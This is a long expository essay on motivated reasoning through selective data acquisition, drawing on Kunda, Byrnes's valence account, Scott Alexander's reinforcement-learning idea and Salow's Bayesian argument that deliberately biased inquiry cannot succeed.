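# Motivated reasoning through selective data acquisition

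## Where a desire can enter the forming of a belief

Motivated reasoning is thinking whose conclusion depends partly on what the thinker wants to be true or wants to believe. A smoker who doubts the research on smoking may be doing it, and so may a football fan who dismisses a defeat as a fluke. Francis Bacon wrote in 1620 that once people have settled on an opinion, they find support for it in everything else and neglect or explain away evidence against it. Psychologists spent much of the twentieth century arguing over whether desire played a part in this. Most now accept that it does, and the debate has shifted to how desire influences belief.

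Desire may enter through selective data acquisition, by influencing which observations a person gathers. The person chooses what to do, what to attend to, whom to ask or when to stop, and then forms a belief from a one-sided sample. On this account, desire might not affect how the person weighs the evidence.

### Two kinds of goal

Much of the later work starts from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a review by the social psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990). She defined motivation as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome of a given reasoning task". The "outcome" here is the conclusion the reasoner reaches, not an outcome in the world.

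Kunda divided such motives in two. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right conclusion, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular conclusion. Experimenters usually create accuracy goals by making mistakes matter more, for instance by telling people they will have to justify their judgments to others. People then think harder and rely less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. In Philip Tetlock's experiments, which Kunda reviews, this instruction helped only when people received it before they saw the material. It had no effect when they received it after reading but before judging, apparently because thinking carefully at that point could not make up for information they had failed to take in. Accuracy goals do not always help, since people who expected to justify their predictions were more easily swayed by irrelevant information because they tried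 to use everything they were given.

Kunda counted both kinds as motivated reasoning. The term now mostly refers to cases where a directional goal outweighs the wish to be accurate. This report uses that narrower sense from here on.

Kunda's main claim about directional goals is that they have limits. People try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they can find enough evidence to support it. Kunda calls this the "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she took from Pyszczynski and Greenberg. For example, a student who wants to believe she will do well at university recalls her past successes more readily than her failures, and works out a theory of why her character suits academic life. She feels she has looked at the evidence, but does not notice that her memories could also support the opposite conclusion.

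People need data to sustain the illusion that they are being objective. If they could believe something at will, they would have no use for one-sided evidence.

### Three points of entry

*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) sorts the possible routes into three stages: choosing new information, evaluating it, and retrieving it from memory. A coffee drinker who hears of a study linking coffee to heart disease can leave the article unread. He can also read it and find fault with the sample size, which he would never have checked in a study favorable to coffee. This is biased evaluation, which means giving the same evidence more or less weight depending on whether its message is welcome. Or he can read the article and accept it, but six months later remember only the reassuring studies.

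The first route is the least prominent of the three in Kunda's review. She left out studies of which people or information someone would like to observe, unless the choice itself showed biased reasoning. Most later research also focused on evaluation. Hutmacher and colleagues regard evaluation as the clearest case of motivated reasoning, because the motive behind a selection is hard to identify. A conservative who reads a left-wing newspaper may be open-minded, or may be collecting material for a rebuttal. Since reading the other side and avoiding it can both be motivated, a record of what people read does not by itself show why they read it.

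The routes are also less distinct than the list suggests. Kunda's mechanism is a biased search through memory, which is a kind of sampling from information the person already has. But people can only recall what they once took in. A manager who never opened a complaint cannot later recall what it said, however honestly she tries, so her choice of what to read limits every later step in forming the belief.

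Desire may also enter at a fourth stage, updating, when a belief changes in response to evidence that has already been chosen and weighed. Several research groups have reported that people update more in response to good news than to bad, but critics suspect that this is a statistical artefact of the experimental designs. According to Hutmacher and colleagues, Sommer and colleagues proposed in 2024 that updating is "cognitively impenetrable", meaning that desires cannot influence it. If they are right, people control their beliefs only indirectly, through what they look at and how they process it, and all of the bias must arise in the earlier stages. The question is still open. The case for selective data acquisition does not depend on the answer, though it would be considerably stronger if Sommer and colleagues were right.

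### Wanting something and expecting it

Confirmation bias need not involve a desire, although people often use the term interchangeably with "motivated reasoning". In *Confirmation Bias*, Nickerson (1998) uses it for seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour an existing belief, expectation or hypothesis, usually without noticing. For example, a driver whose car will not start suspects the fuel pump. Because she has the pump in mind, she checks it and never tests the battery. Her search favours the pump explanation even though she hopes it is wrong, since a new pump is expensive.

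People can also search for evidence that supports what they want to be true, even when they expect the opposite. A supporter who expects his team to lose on Saturday but badly wants it to win might spend Friday evening looking for the one commentator who gives it a chance.

People normally expect what they want, so an observer cannot tell whether the wish or the expectation shaped a belief. Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, separated the two by asking people before the 2016 US presidential election whom they wanted to win and whom they expected to win. Of the 811 people in the analysis, 314 wanted Donald Trump to win but expected Hillary Clinton to. For them, a poll favouring Trump was welcome but unexpected, and a poll favouring Clinton was unwelcome but expected. Participants moved further towards a poll when it favoured the candidate they wanted, whatever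 they had expected beforehand. However, the experimenters chose which poll each person saw, so the result concerns only how people use evidence, not how they acquire it. Tappin told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that it remained an open question whether the biases towards what people want and what they expect can be separated in the same way when people search for information.

Kunda raised the possibility that desire only supplies the question. A man who hopes for a pleasant evening asks himself "Is my date nice?" and not "Is my date unpleasant?". He then tests that hypothesis in the ordinary way, and since people tend to look for instances that fit the hypothesis they are testing, he finds evidence of niceness. In its strongest form, this account gives desire no further role, so a hopeful person and an indifferent one who asked the same question would proceed alike. Kunda did not commit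 herself to the strongest form. She thought that motivated people might also search harder, or keep asking convenient questions, such as whether a study's method is faulty or the researcher is incompetent, until something turned up. Either way, choosing a question affects which data a person gathers, because the question determines what they look for.

### Wanting an outcome and wanting a belief

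"What the thinker wants" covers two kinds of preference, which affect the search quite differently. An outcome preference is a wish that the world be a certain way, as when a hungry man choosing a restaurant wants a good meal. A belief preference is a wish to hold a certain belief, whether or not it is true. The man's sister has a belief preference if she told the whole family that a new restaurant was wonderful and wants to keep thinking so.

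Honest reviews help the brother because he wants to avoid a bad dinner. The same reviews could threaten the belief the sister wants to hold. So an outcome preference usually gives a person a reason to seek accurate information, while a belief preference can give a reason to avoid it. Many real desires mix the two, which makes them hard to classify from outside.

Formal models of motivated reasoning differ on which of the two they build in. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) attaches utility to states of the world. Write $\mu(\omega \mid s)$ for the probability that an unbiased reasoner gives to a state $\omega$ after seeing a signal $s$, and $U(\omega)$ for how good that state would be for the agent. The biased agent's probability is then

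$$\hat{\mu}(\omega \mid s) = \frac{\mu(\omega \mid s)\, f(U(\omega))}{\sum_{\omega'} \mu(\omega' \mid s)\, f(U(\omega'))}$$

where $f$ is a positive function that rises with utility. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that the evidence leaves success and failure equally likely, and that $f$ is twice as large for success. The agent then believes in success with probability two thirds. In this formula desire acts on the weighing: two agents see the same signal, and the one with more at stake reads more hope into it. An outcome preference can therefore distort a belief without any selection of data, if minds do work like this.

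*On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) models an agent that prefers one belief and picks its own evidence. The agent gains utility from being sure of a particular answer and loses utility for moving away from its current view. A parameter, λ, sets the weight of this penalty. The agent chooses between evidence that supports the preferred answer but would force a large change of mind, and evidence that opposes the answer but lies close to its current view. When λ is low, the preference dominates. When λ is high, the penalty dominates, and the agent may even choose the opposing evidence because it requires a smaller change. If the supporting evidence also requires the smaller change, the agent never has a reason to look at the opposing evidence. This is probably the common case in daily life, since people tend to already believe much of what they would like to believe.

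### The loop in four steps

Selective data acquisition becomes more than a single lapse when the belief it produces affects the next choice, as can happen with a manager who has launched a product.

1. She wants it to succeed. She also argued for it against her colleagues, and would hate to have been wrong.
2. Her assistant sorts the customers' letters into praise and complaints. She opens the praise first and on most days gets no further.
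3. After a month she has read nearly all the happy letters and only a handful of the others. Every letter is genuine, and she has read each one fairly.
4. She now believes that customers love the product. The complaints look like the work of a few cranks, hardly worth an afternoon, so the following month she reads even fewer of them.

The desire acts only at the second step of this sequence, and she doesn't have to misread or forget any letters. The effect depends on which desire she has. Her wish for the product to succeed should, by itself, lead her to read the complaints, because they would show her what to fix, but her wish to have been right leads her to the praise, as does the unpleasantness of reading complaints. The loop also depends on the letters being her main source of information, because quarterly sales figures reach her whether she likes them or not.

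### How beliefs and habits learn

The standard account of how evidence should change a belief is Bayesian updating, which is simplest to describe in odds. A person starts with odds for a claim, say even odds (1 to 1) that the product is a success. She then multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of each new observation, which is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. As Nickerson stresses, an observation that is about equally probable either way has a ratio near one, so it should barely change the odds, however well it seems to fit the claim.

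Suppose that 80 per cent of the letters about a successful product would be happy, against 40 per cent for a failure. A happy letter then doubles the odds of success (80 to 40), and an unhappy one cuts them to a third (20 to 60). Ten letters arrive, four happy and six unhappy, as would be typical for a failure. Someone who starts at even odds and reads all ten ends with odds of 16 to 729, a probability of success of about 2 per cent. The manager, who reads only the four happy ones, ends with odds of 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. Her arithmetic is correct, but she has treated letters from the praise folder as a random sample of all the post.

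Brains and machines rarely do this calculation explicitly. Much of what they know is stored in a world model, which predicts what they will observe. One way to train a world model is self-supervised learning, in which the model predicts incoming data and corrects itself by the error. This training doesn't use reward, so when someone who hopes for a full wallet opens an empty one, they still see that it is empty, and their model adjusts in that direction. But the model learns only from the data it receives. If the manager's world model receives mostly praise, it comes to predict praise, and its predictions come true as long as she keeps to the same folder.

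In reinforcement learning, a learner tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that are followed by reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Opening a letter of praise is pleasant and opening a complaint is not, so the manager's policy shifts towards opening the praise folder without her ever deciding that it should.

When one mind does both kinds of learning, a belief can go wrong even if each kind works as it should, because the policy learns from reward and also chooses the data that the world model learns from. Steven Byrnes, who writes on the brain and AI safety, bases his explanation of motivated reasoning in *Valence & Beliefs* on this division between policy and world model.

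## How wanting steers attention and attention steers learning

Hardly anyone keeps opening an empty wallet, expecting each time to find it full of cash. In *Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes takes this as a sign that brains have some way of limiting wishful thinking, which he attributes to the world model being trained by prediction error instead of reward.

Reward does train people's choices, however. Those choices determine where people look, what they read, whom they talk to and where they spend their time, and so what their world models learn from. Byrnes calls this a loophole. As an example, he imagines wanting to believe sincerely that socialists tend to be violent. He could not will himself to believe it with no evidence at all, although he grants that very flimsy evidence can be enough. But he could search the internet for news stories about violent socialists, read the top fifty, and avoid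 thinking too hard about what he was doing. His world model would learn from those stories in the usual way, and he would end up with the belief he wanted.

He knows how he found the stories, so he has to avoid thinking about it. If he kept it in mind, he might discount them. How much the stories could still change a rational person's beliefs is a separate, mathematical question.

### A signal that keeps or drops thoughts

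Few people deceive themselves this deliberately, so for the loophole to matter in ordinary life, something has to bias many small choices without anyone planning it. Byrnes's candidate is valence, the brain's running signal of how good or bad the current thought is. The *Introduction* to his Valence series (2023) describes someone who thinks of opening the window. If the thought has positive valence, it stays and she gets up, but if it has negative valence, another, partly random thought replaces it. Byrnes compares this to a bacterium that keeps swimming in the same direction while things go well and otherwise turns at random.

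Valence belongs to a thought, so the same activity can have different valences. A man with mixed feelings about going to the gym finds it appealing when he thinks of it as keeping his New Year's resolution, and unappealing when he thinks of the noise, the cold and the smell. Valence also differs from pleasure. Someone who feels cold will climb the stairs to get a sweater without enjoying the climb, because she is thinking about the sweater. The valence of a plan therefore depends partly on the expected consequences she has in mind, which her brain has learned to judge from past rewards and punishments.

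### The counterargument that goes unread

Suppose a doctor has recommended the same diet for twenty years, and a colleague sends her a long, careful article arguing that it does harm. Byrnes describes the general case. She has learned over her lifetime that when she reads a good argument against something she believes, and honestly tries to understand it, she sometimes ends up in doubt. Doubt about the diet would be unpleasant. Her friends in the profession might respect her less, and she would have to rebuild her understanding of the whole subject and admit she had been wrong.

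People are good at seeing where a plan leads, so the plan to read the article feels unpleasant before the doubt it would raise exists. Someone thinks "I'll go through this properly tonight", the thought has negative valence, and they start thinking about dinner instead.

The doctor has not judged the article at all, fairly or unfairly. She may even wish she wanted to read it, but in Byrnes's account her reluctance still influences what she does and what she attends to.

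A reader who avoids opposing articles to protect her belief should probably avoid strong counterarguments more than weak ones. A weak article poses little threat to her belief, and she might enjoy reading it. Someone who skips opposing articles because she expects them to waste her time would instead avoid the weak ones more. Researchers could tell the two readers apart by varying how strong they expect an article to be, even though neither would finish many articles by the other side.

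*Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (2026), by a former researcher on the brain basis of cognitive biases, gives much the same description. It likens motivated reasoning to a miniature "ugh field", Roko Mijic's term for a topic that someone has learned to avoid because thinking about it feels bad. The writer had put off the post for fear of writing it badly and turning readers against the subject. The post adds that accurate answers are usually rewarding too, and that the brain combines its predictions of that reward with predictions of comfort and peer approval. A person who enjoys changing her mind therefore has some protection against motivated reasoning.

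### Coconuts and widgets

The same signal affects what people manage to think of when there is nothing to read. Byrnes imagines wanting to eat a coconut without knowing how to open it, so he looks for a plan of the form "I do something, and then the coconut is open". He holds the ending in mind and tries different beginnings until the whole plan is plausible under his world model. Byrnes assumes that the valences of the parts of a thought roughly add up, so the open coconut makes each attempt more appealing, including the attempts that lead nowhere, and he keeps going.

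Now he has designed a widget, and he decides to work out why it might fail. He has to hold in mind the ending "and then the widget fails", which would mean embarrassment and a lot of extra work. That makes every thought in the search less appealing. He is likely to avoid starting, and if he does start, he will stop at the slightest excuse.

Some invented numbers show how the sum works. Let the effort of trying out a beginning count for −1, the open coconut for +3 and the failed widget for −3. Then

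$$V_{\text{coconut}} = -1 + 3 = +2, \qquad V_{\text{widget}} = -1 - 3 = -4.$$

The effort is the same in both cases, and the widget's flaws may be no harder to find than a way into the coconut. The designer gives up because a thought continues when its sum is positive and ends when it is negative. He is left with a list of reasons to expect success, which came easily, and almost no reasons to expect failure. If he takes the lack of reasons to expect failure as a sign that the design is sound, he makes the same mistake as someone who reads only favourable letters.

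Byrnes points to red teams, groups whose job is to find what is wrong with a plan. Organisations often staff them with people who did not make the plan and who want it to fail for as long as they play the role. This fits his account but is weak evidence for it, because outsiders also bring different knowledge and do not share the assumptions that led the designer into the flaw. Isolating the effect of valence would require changing what a designer wants without changing what he knows, for instance by paying him for each fault he finds in his own widget.

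People do not always want to succeed. Byrnes mentions small children who dramatically pretend they cannot do something easy because an adult has told them to do it without help. Such a child wants to fail, and quickly thinks of reasons why the task is impossible. Adults sometimes do the same, though they are better at hiding it from others and from themselves.

### Worry as an exception

A parent whose child has missed curfew keeps imagining an accident, an arrest, or a murder. This is a kind of brainstorming, though the parent hates every possibility. By the reasoning about the coconut, the parent would have to want the child to be in danger. Byrnes allows that this may occasionally happen, for example with a parent who argued against letting the child go out and would now like to be right. Otherwise, he accepts the case as a counterexample and explains it by a different mechanism.

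Byrnes distinguishes voluntary from involuntary attention. Attention is voluntary when the brain's main reward-learning system directs it, meaning that the person attends to something because the thought of doing so has positive valence. This includes attention driven by urges that the person disowns. Attention is involuntary when anything else directs it, as with a very itchy arm. He thinks that the itch signal travels from the nerves to the brainstem and acts on attention from there, bypassing the reward system. Attention limits which thoughts are possible, so while the arm itches, nearly every thought has to be about the itch. A thought with negative valence drops out as usual, but the next one is also about the itch. He suggests that anxiety restricts a parent's thoughts in the same way.

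In April 2026 Byrnes refined this account. He now compares anxious attention to the orienting reflex, which makes people turn towards an unexpected loud sound. He thinks an anxious person has a similar reflex directed inwards, which intermittently pulls attention to the feeling of anxiety and brings a burst of negative valence, displeasure and bodily arousal. Intense anxiety may set it off several times a second, and mild anxiety less often. The reflex interrupts thought, whereas in the earlier version anxiety restricted it more or less continuously.

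The exception might be large. In people who worry a lot, involuntary attention would direct much of their thinking and supply a one-sided set of bad possibilities. Dread of a tax bill can make one person leave the envelope shut and keep another awake doing sums. Byrnes has a mechanism for each reaction, but he gives no rule for predicting which one a given person will have.

### How people find out that they were wrong

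Searching for one's own mistakes is unappealing, but some people still do it. Worry drives some of them to check their work, though Byrnes doesn't recommend relying on worry. He suggests making it less painful to be wrong and more attractive to check. People can make being wrong less painful, for example, by treating fewer of their opinions as part of who they are, or by picturing beforehand how they would cope if a belief turned out to be false. To make checking more attractive, a designer may take pride in always asking how his plans could fail, and spend time with people who admire the habit. Using the numbers above, suppose that failure now counts for −1 and the pride for +3. The search for flaws then comes to −1 − 1 + 3 = +1, and the designer carries on with it.

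Many such habits form without advice. Most people do not fool themselves about whether they packed an umbrella. Someone who wrongly assumes it is in the bag gets wet the same day, and after a few times learns through reinforcement to look. A voter who is wrong about trade policy suffers no direct and immediate consequence, so Byrnes expects motivated reasoning to be worse in politics. He thinks wider use of prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen, might help a little.

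The comparison between umbrellas and politics mixes two differences. Being wrong about an umbrella has quick consequences, but people also have little invested in the belief and don't risk losing friends by admitting they forgot one. Either difference could explain why people are honest with themselves about umbrellas. A better comparison would use a belief that people care about deeply and that soon hurts them if it's false, such as a gambler's belief in his own skill. Byrnes's account predicts that prompt losses should weaken this belief if the gambler connects them with his judgement, but he may not.

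### When feelings shape the categories

In Byrnes's account, valence also affects belief in ways other than data selection. People can feel the valence of their own thoughts, so the world model receives it as an input, along with sights and sounds. The brain forms concepts by grouping similar things, and how a thing feels is part of what makes it similar to others. A person who likes religion and dislikes Scientology is therefore apt to say that Scientology isn't really a religion.

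Byrnes uses this to reinterpret a well-known 2000 study by Finucane and colleagues, who asked people to rate the risks and benefits of technologies such as nuclear power and food preservatives. People who saw large benefits tended to see small risks, especially when they had to answer quickly, and reading a short text about benefits also changed their view of the risks. Finucane and colleagues concluded that people derive both ratings from a general feeling about the technology. Byrnes suspects that some participants, when asked how "beneficial" preservatives are, instead answered whether preservatives are good on the whole.

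He also argues that a feeling can be fair evidence. If you like a company because it makes excellent mufflers, its tires are probably decent too. But a person whose categories already follow his likes and dislikes will sort even a balanced set of facts unevenly. For example, such a person can honestly count the crimes of religious groups and still leave out Scientology because he doesn't class it as a religion.

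### Alexander's misapplied reinforcement

In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reaches a similar idea by imagining a traveller who visits lion country and barely survives. The experience makes the traveller less likely to plan such trips, as it should. But seeing a lion is also a bad experience, so if reward trained the visual cortex as it trains planning, the visual cortex would learn to stop recognising lions, and the traveller would be eaten. Alexander concludes that reward trains the brain regions that produce behaviour but not the regions that identify what is there.

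Some actions belong to both kinds. Someone who notices a yellowish blob at the edge of his vision has to turn his head to find out whether it is a lion, and most people would. Yet people who suspect that they have fallen behind on their taxes put off opening their budgeting program, while their finances get worse. Alexander guesses that the brain handles a task as new as taxes with a mixture of machinery, only some of which reward can train. If reward could train all of it, people could learn to be certain that their taxes were done, despite any letter from the tax office. They might learn only to avoid checking if reward could train 5 per cent of it. On this proposal, motivated reasoning happens when people try to find out the truth with machinery that reward can partly train.

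Alexander and Byrnes largely agree about the unopened budgeting program, but they differ over what happens once a person has looked. In Alexander's account, reward can influence how strongly the person updates on an unwelcome fact and whether they make excuses for it, so it could distort how they weigh evidence directly, as well as how they gather it. Byrnes's loophole works through attention and action, which determine what the world model learns from.

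In *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander answers several readers who objected that a good reward learner would have no reason to stop seeing lions. One commenter, Fox, pointed out that reinforcement learning compares actions in a given situation. When there is a lion, running away is better than staying, so the learner benefits from knowing that the lion is there. Fox thought that people leave tax letters unopened because their dislike of opening one outweighs what they expect to gain. Others stressed that ignoring a lion does harm at once, while the consequences of ignoring a tax office may take years to arrive.

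Alexander replies with a thought experiment in which he owns some Bitcoin, checks the price every day and never sells. A green arrow makes him feel clever and rich, and a red one makes him feel stupid and poor, but he is never rewarded later for reading the arrow correctly. He still would not begin to see red arrows as green, so something other than later rewards must keep his vision accurate. He concedes that reward might train only the broad principles of vision, in which case misreading the arrow would require changes that damaged the rest of his sight.

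He also describes visiting friends who sometimes leave brownies on their kitchen counter. He was on a diet and did not want to see any brownies, but he didn't want to miss them either. He glanced at the edge of the counter and avoided looking at the part where brownies were most likely to be. His conflicting wishes changed where he looked, with no sign that they changed what he saw there. This is only one remembered anecdote, but it shows the pattern Byrnes describes occurring within a second or less.

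Another commenter, Gabriel, who had trained monkeys for neuroscience experiments, proposed a rule for which thoughts win attention:

$$\text{salience} = \text{probability of being right} \times \text{value if right}.$$

Multiplying probability by value, a thought with a 10 per cent chance of being right and a value of 20 scores 2. A thought with a 90 per cent chance and a value of 1 scores 0.9, so the unlikely thought gets the attention. If experience soon cut the unlikely thought's probability to 1 per cent, its score would drop to 0.2 and the other thought would get the attention instead. Gabriel expects wishful thoughts to dominate in abstract matters, where people get no clear feedback on the probabilities. Byrnes makes the same prediction from the umbrella example.

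One reader preferred the conventional explanation for self-deception, that people argue more convincingly for views they sincerely hold. Alexander replied that this may explain why it exists, but that he was asking how brains produce it.

### What rests on brain research

Byrnes had already argued against reward-trained perception in *Is RL involved in sensory processing?* (2021). His best example, from the comments, is a school report. Opening it and finding top grades is rewarding, but the brain can only register the reward after its cortex has read the grades. If that reward also trained the reading, the cortex would learn to see top grades on every report.

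One commenter objected that DeepMind's Atari agent learned both to see and to play well from the game's score alone. Byrnes answered that the score comes from the game, so the agent cannot raise it by misperceiving the screen. An agent whose misperception leads it into a snake pit can also start again and learn from the failure, which an animal cannot do. This is a good argument against training low-level vision by reward, but it applies less to how brains weigh abstract evidence, where mistakes are rarely fatal.

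Some experiments seemed to find reward signals in the primary visual cortex. In one, macaques had to look at a dot whose colour determined the size of their reward, and the activity of the neurons varied with the reward. Byrnes attributed this to attention. A person who loves finding pennies looks at a penny more intently than at a nickel, and the effect of reward in the monkeys appeared about as quickly as effects of attention usually do. In another experiment, rats learned to expect water after a certain number of licks, and their visual cortex became active at the expected moment. When the experimenters changed the number, the activity moved to the new moment, unless they had blocked the chemical acetylcholine in that region. Byrnes thinks acetylcholine sets how fast a region learns but doesn't carry information about what was rewarding.

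Byrnes came to think that reward affects perception indirectly. Reward trains attention, and a sensory region learns faster when attention is on it, so it becomes especially good at recognising the patterns that a person finds worth looking at. Attention would then influence both which data the brain takes in and how much it learns from each piece. Byrnes has since warned readers not to assume that he still endorses everything in the 2021 post.

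More recent work supports the broad division. *Where learning paths meet* (Ferrari, de Lange and Akrami, 2026), a review of learning with and without reward, describes mice that explored a maze freely and later used what they had learned to find a water port quickly. In another study, disrupting part of the hippocampus stopped mice from learning unrewarded sequences of sounds, although they could still tell the sounds apart and were no less motivated. For learning from reward, there is growing evidence that midbrain dopamine neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got.

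The division is not clean, however. Dopamine also seems to respond when a reward changes in type but not in value, which looks more like an error in predicting the world. Ferrari and colleagues say it is unclear whether dopamine plays a part in learning without reward. They also note that an agent has to choose between exploring and using what it already knows, so its model may contain little beyond what was useful for getting reward. Byrnes's loophole works in a similar way, but the gaps in this model are about things the agent had no use for, and they can form without the agent wanting to believe anything.

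Byrnes offered a more specific explanation for the difference between lions and tax letters in a comment to Alexander. He believes the inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, gets a dopamine burst when something scary or exciting happens. Noticing a lion would then be rewarding for that region, even though it is bad for the person. Opening an email, by contrast, depends on high-level decisions, which the main reward system trains. He referred to his earlier post *Big picture of phasic dopamine*. In January 2023 he added a note to that post saying it contains "important errors", though he still thinks much of the broad picture is right. The explanation is best treated as a conjecture.

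### What each account predicts

The examples of the coconut, the widget, the parent and the umbrella rest on introspection. Readers can compare them with their own experience, but Byrnes reports no experiment that measured valence while people searched for flaws in their plans. He writes in the *Introduction* that it should feel "almost tautological" that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence. This is fine as a definition, but if the only evidence that a designer disliked thinking about failure is that he stopped, the dislike does not explain why he stopped. A test needs a separate measure of what the person wants, taken before the search begins. Guessing what they want is not always enough, as the children who want to fail show.

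With such a measure, Byrnes's account predicts that people will find more flaws in a rival's design than in their own, even when they know both equally well. It also predicts that the gap will shrink when they stand to gain from finding their own mistakes. Alexander would expect the same, because he and Byrnes both think reward trains the decision to look.

Byrnes's and Alexander's accounts make different predictions when two people with opposite wishes have the same evidence. If both read all of it and attend to it equally, Byrnes's loophole lets their wishes affect their conclusions only through the slant already built into each reader's concepts. Alexander expects some difference even without that slant, since reward can also affect how people weigh evidence. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, models such an effect computationally by adding value to the Bayesian calculation of belief.

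Byrnes could also explain the polling experiment by Tappin, van der Leer and McKay. The experiment seems at first to favour Alexander and Rigoli, because the experimenters chose the poll and people still moved further towards welcome results. But after reading an unwelcome poll, a supporter can look for reasons why it might be wrong, and he wants to find them, just as he would want to find a way into the coconut. A supporter who likes the poll has no such reason to keep thinking. The apparent bias in how people weigh the poll could therefore come from a one-sided selection of thoughts.

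That reply makes Byrnes's account hard to refute with an ordinary questionnaire. An experimenter could test it better by showing people a single plain result and asking for their judgement before they have time to look for objections. If their wishes affected that judgement as much as they do after a minute's thought, selection among thoughts could not be the main cause of the effect.

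## When choosing the evidence can move a belief

Byrnes imagines a reader of fifty stories about violent socialists who has to avoid thinking about how he found them. If he kept that in mind and reasoned perfectly, he could not expect the stories to move his beliefs in the direction he wanted, although they still might. This result from probability theory depends on conditions that real people often fail to meet.

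### The average of future beliefs

Suppose a person is about to learn which of the possibilities $E_1, E_2, \dots, E_n$ is true. Exactly one of them is, and she will update on it by Bayes' rule. Her present probability for a claim $H$ then equals the average of the probabilities she might end up with, each weighted by how likely she now thinks it is. This is the martingale property:

$$P(H) = \sum_{j} P(E_j)\,P(H \mid E_j).$$

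Each term $P(E_j)\,P(H \mid E_j)$ equals $P(H \text{ and } E_j)$ by the definition of conditional probability. Exactly one of the possibilities $E_j$ occurs, so these terms add up to $P(H)$.

The manager again thinks her product is equally likely to be a success or a failure, and she is about to open one letter drawn at random from all the post. If the product is a success, 80 per cent of the letters are happy, and if it is a failure, 40 per cent are, so she expects a happy letter with probability 0.6. A happy letter would raise her probability of success from 1/2 to 2/3, and an unhappy one would lower it to 1/4. Weighted by the chance of each letter, the average of her possible new beliefs is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.5, the same as her current belief.

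The equation also holds for any other source she could consult, as long as her choice of source is not itself a clue about the product. Her choice can affect how far her belief is likely to move and how often it moves up, but a source that nearly always raises her belief slightly must occasionally lower it a lot. For example, a kind friend's reports might have a 90 per cent chance of raising her belief from 0.5 to 0.55. In the other 10 per cent of cases, her belief would have to fall to 0.05 to keep the average at 0.5.

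### Salow's argument

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that a rational person could bring herself to believe something by choosing which evidence to look at. Someone trying to believe that God exists, he suggested, might read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. Bernhard Salow (2018), in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, argues that this plan cannot work for anyone who takes all her evidence into account. His main example is a person who wants to believe that her colleagues like her, whether or not they do, and so talks mostly to those likely to think highly of her.

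Salow judges an inquiry by the evidence it yields, and not by the beliefs it leaves behind. Someone could print the case for a claim in a clean font on good paper and the case against it in Comic Sans. This might well change what she ends up believing, but the evidence would be the same, so it does not count as biasing the inquiry. An inquiry is biased towards a claim when the person, before she starts, expects it to increase the claim's support:

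$$\mathbb{E}[\text{support afterwards} - \text{support now}] > 0.$$

An investigation that is certain to settle the question is unbiased by this definition. If the claim starts with probability $x$, that probability has a chance $x$ of rising by $1-x$ and a chance $1-x$ of falling by $x$, so the expected change is zero. An investigation that might support the claim but could never count against it would be biased.

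The informal argument has four premises.

1. What a fact supports depends on what a person already knows, including how someone selected the fact.
2. A person who biases her inquiry on purpose, with her eyes open, knows how she is selecting.
3. Her present view already allows for what she expects to find. If she is confident that a creationist book contains facts that are hard to explain by evolution, she is already confident that there are such facts.
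4. The book will therefore move her towards creationism only if its facts are more impressive than she expected, and away from it if they are less impressive. She cannot expect them to be more impressive than she expects.

It follows that she can't expect the book to move her either way. Salow illustrates the first premise with a jury that has heard only the prosecution. The case sounds fairly compelling, but the jurors knew in advance that the prosecutor would present only incriminating facts, and these are no worse than they would expect from him. They should keep an open mind until they have heard the defence. If the defence is weaker than they expected, they should conclude that the defendant is probably guilty, even though everything the defence presented was in his favour.

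Suppose a reader starts at even odds on a claim, and a website gives her three supporting facts, each of which she judges twice as likely if the claim is true than if it is false. If she treats them as independent facts from a fair sample, her odds rise to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89. But if she knows the site would have produced three such facts whether or not the claim was true, seeing them has a likelihood ratio of one, and her probability stays at 0.5.

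Most sources fall in between. Suppose the site can find three good facts with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. Three facts should then raise her belief to 0.6, and fewer should lower it to 0.2. She expects three facts with probability 0.75, so her average belief afterwards is again 0.5. In a country of many millions, a search engine could find fifty violent members of almost any large group, so the man with the fifty stories should learn almost nothing from them. The manager may learn the opposite of what she hoped. If she knows that ten letters came and finds only four in the praise folder, she can infer that the other six are complaints and arrive at a belief of 2 per cent without opening any of them.

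### When people cannot tell what their evidence is

Salow does not regard these considerations as conclusive, since somebody might think of a cleverer scheme. He therefore relies on the access principle. On this principle, a person's evidence always entails whether any given thing is part of it. The martingale proof needs this because it assumes that the person can work out from whatever she learns which of the possibilities she is in. Given the principle and some idealisations, including that people forget nothing and see all the logical consequences of what they know, Salow proves that biased inquiry is impossible. He also argues that any failure of the principle would allow somebody to bias an inquiry.

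Many philosophers think the principle does fail. On their view, a person who looks at a red wall in ordinary light has the fact that the wall is red as evidence. A person who looks at a white wall under a red lamp has only the fact that it looks red, and she cannot tell that she lacks the stronger evidence. Salow uses this to design a scheme for becoming more confident that one is popular. A woman whose belief that she is popular starts at 0.5 asks a friend who knows the truth to paint a white wall red if she is popular, and to shine a red light on it if she is not. If she is popular, she sees a red wall and becomes certain of it, and if she is not, she learns nothing and stays at 0.5. Her expected belief after looking is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

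Salow finds it absurd that anyone could reassure herself this way. He concludes that even in good light, looking at the wall gave her evidence only of how it appeared.

Someone who denies the access principle can answer that the friend's involvement spoils the evidence, because a person who knows the lamp may be on can't learn the wall's colour by looking. Salow replies that we can suppose she is almost certainly popular to begin with. The lamp is then very unlikely to be on, and she is in much the same position as anyone who looks at a wall without checking the lighting.

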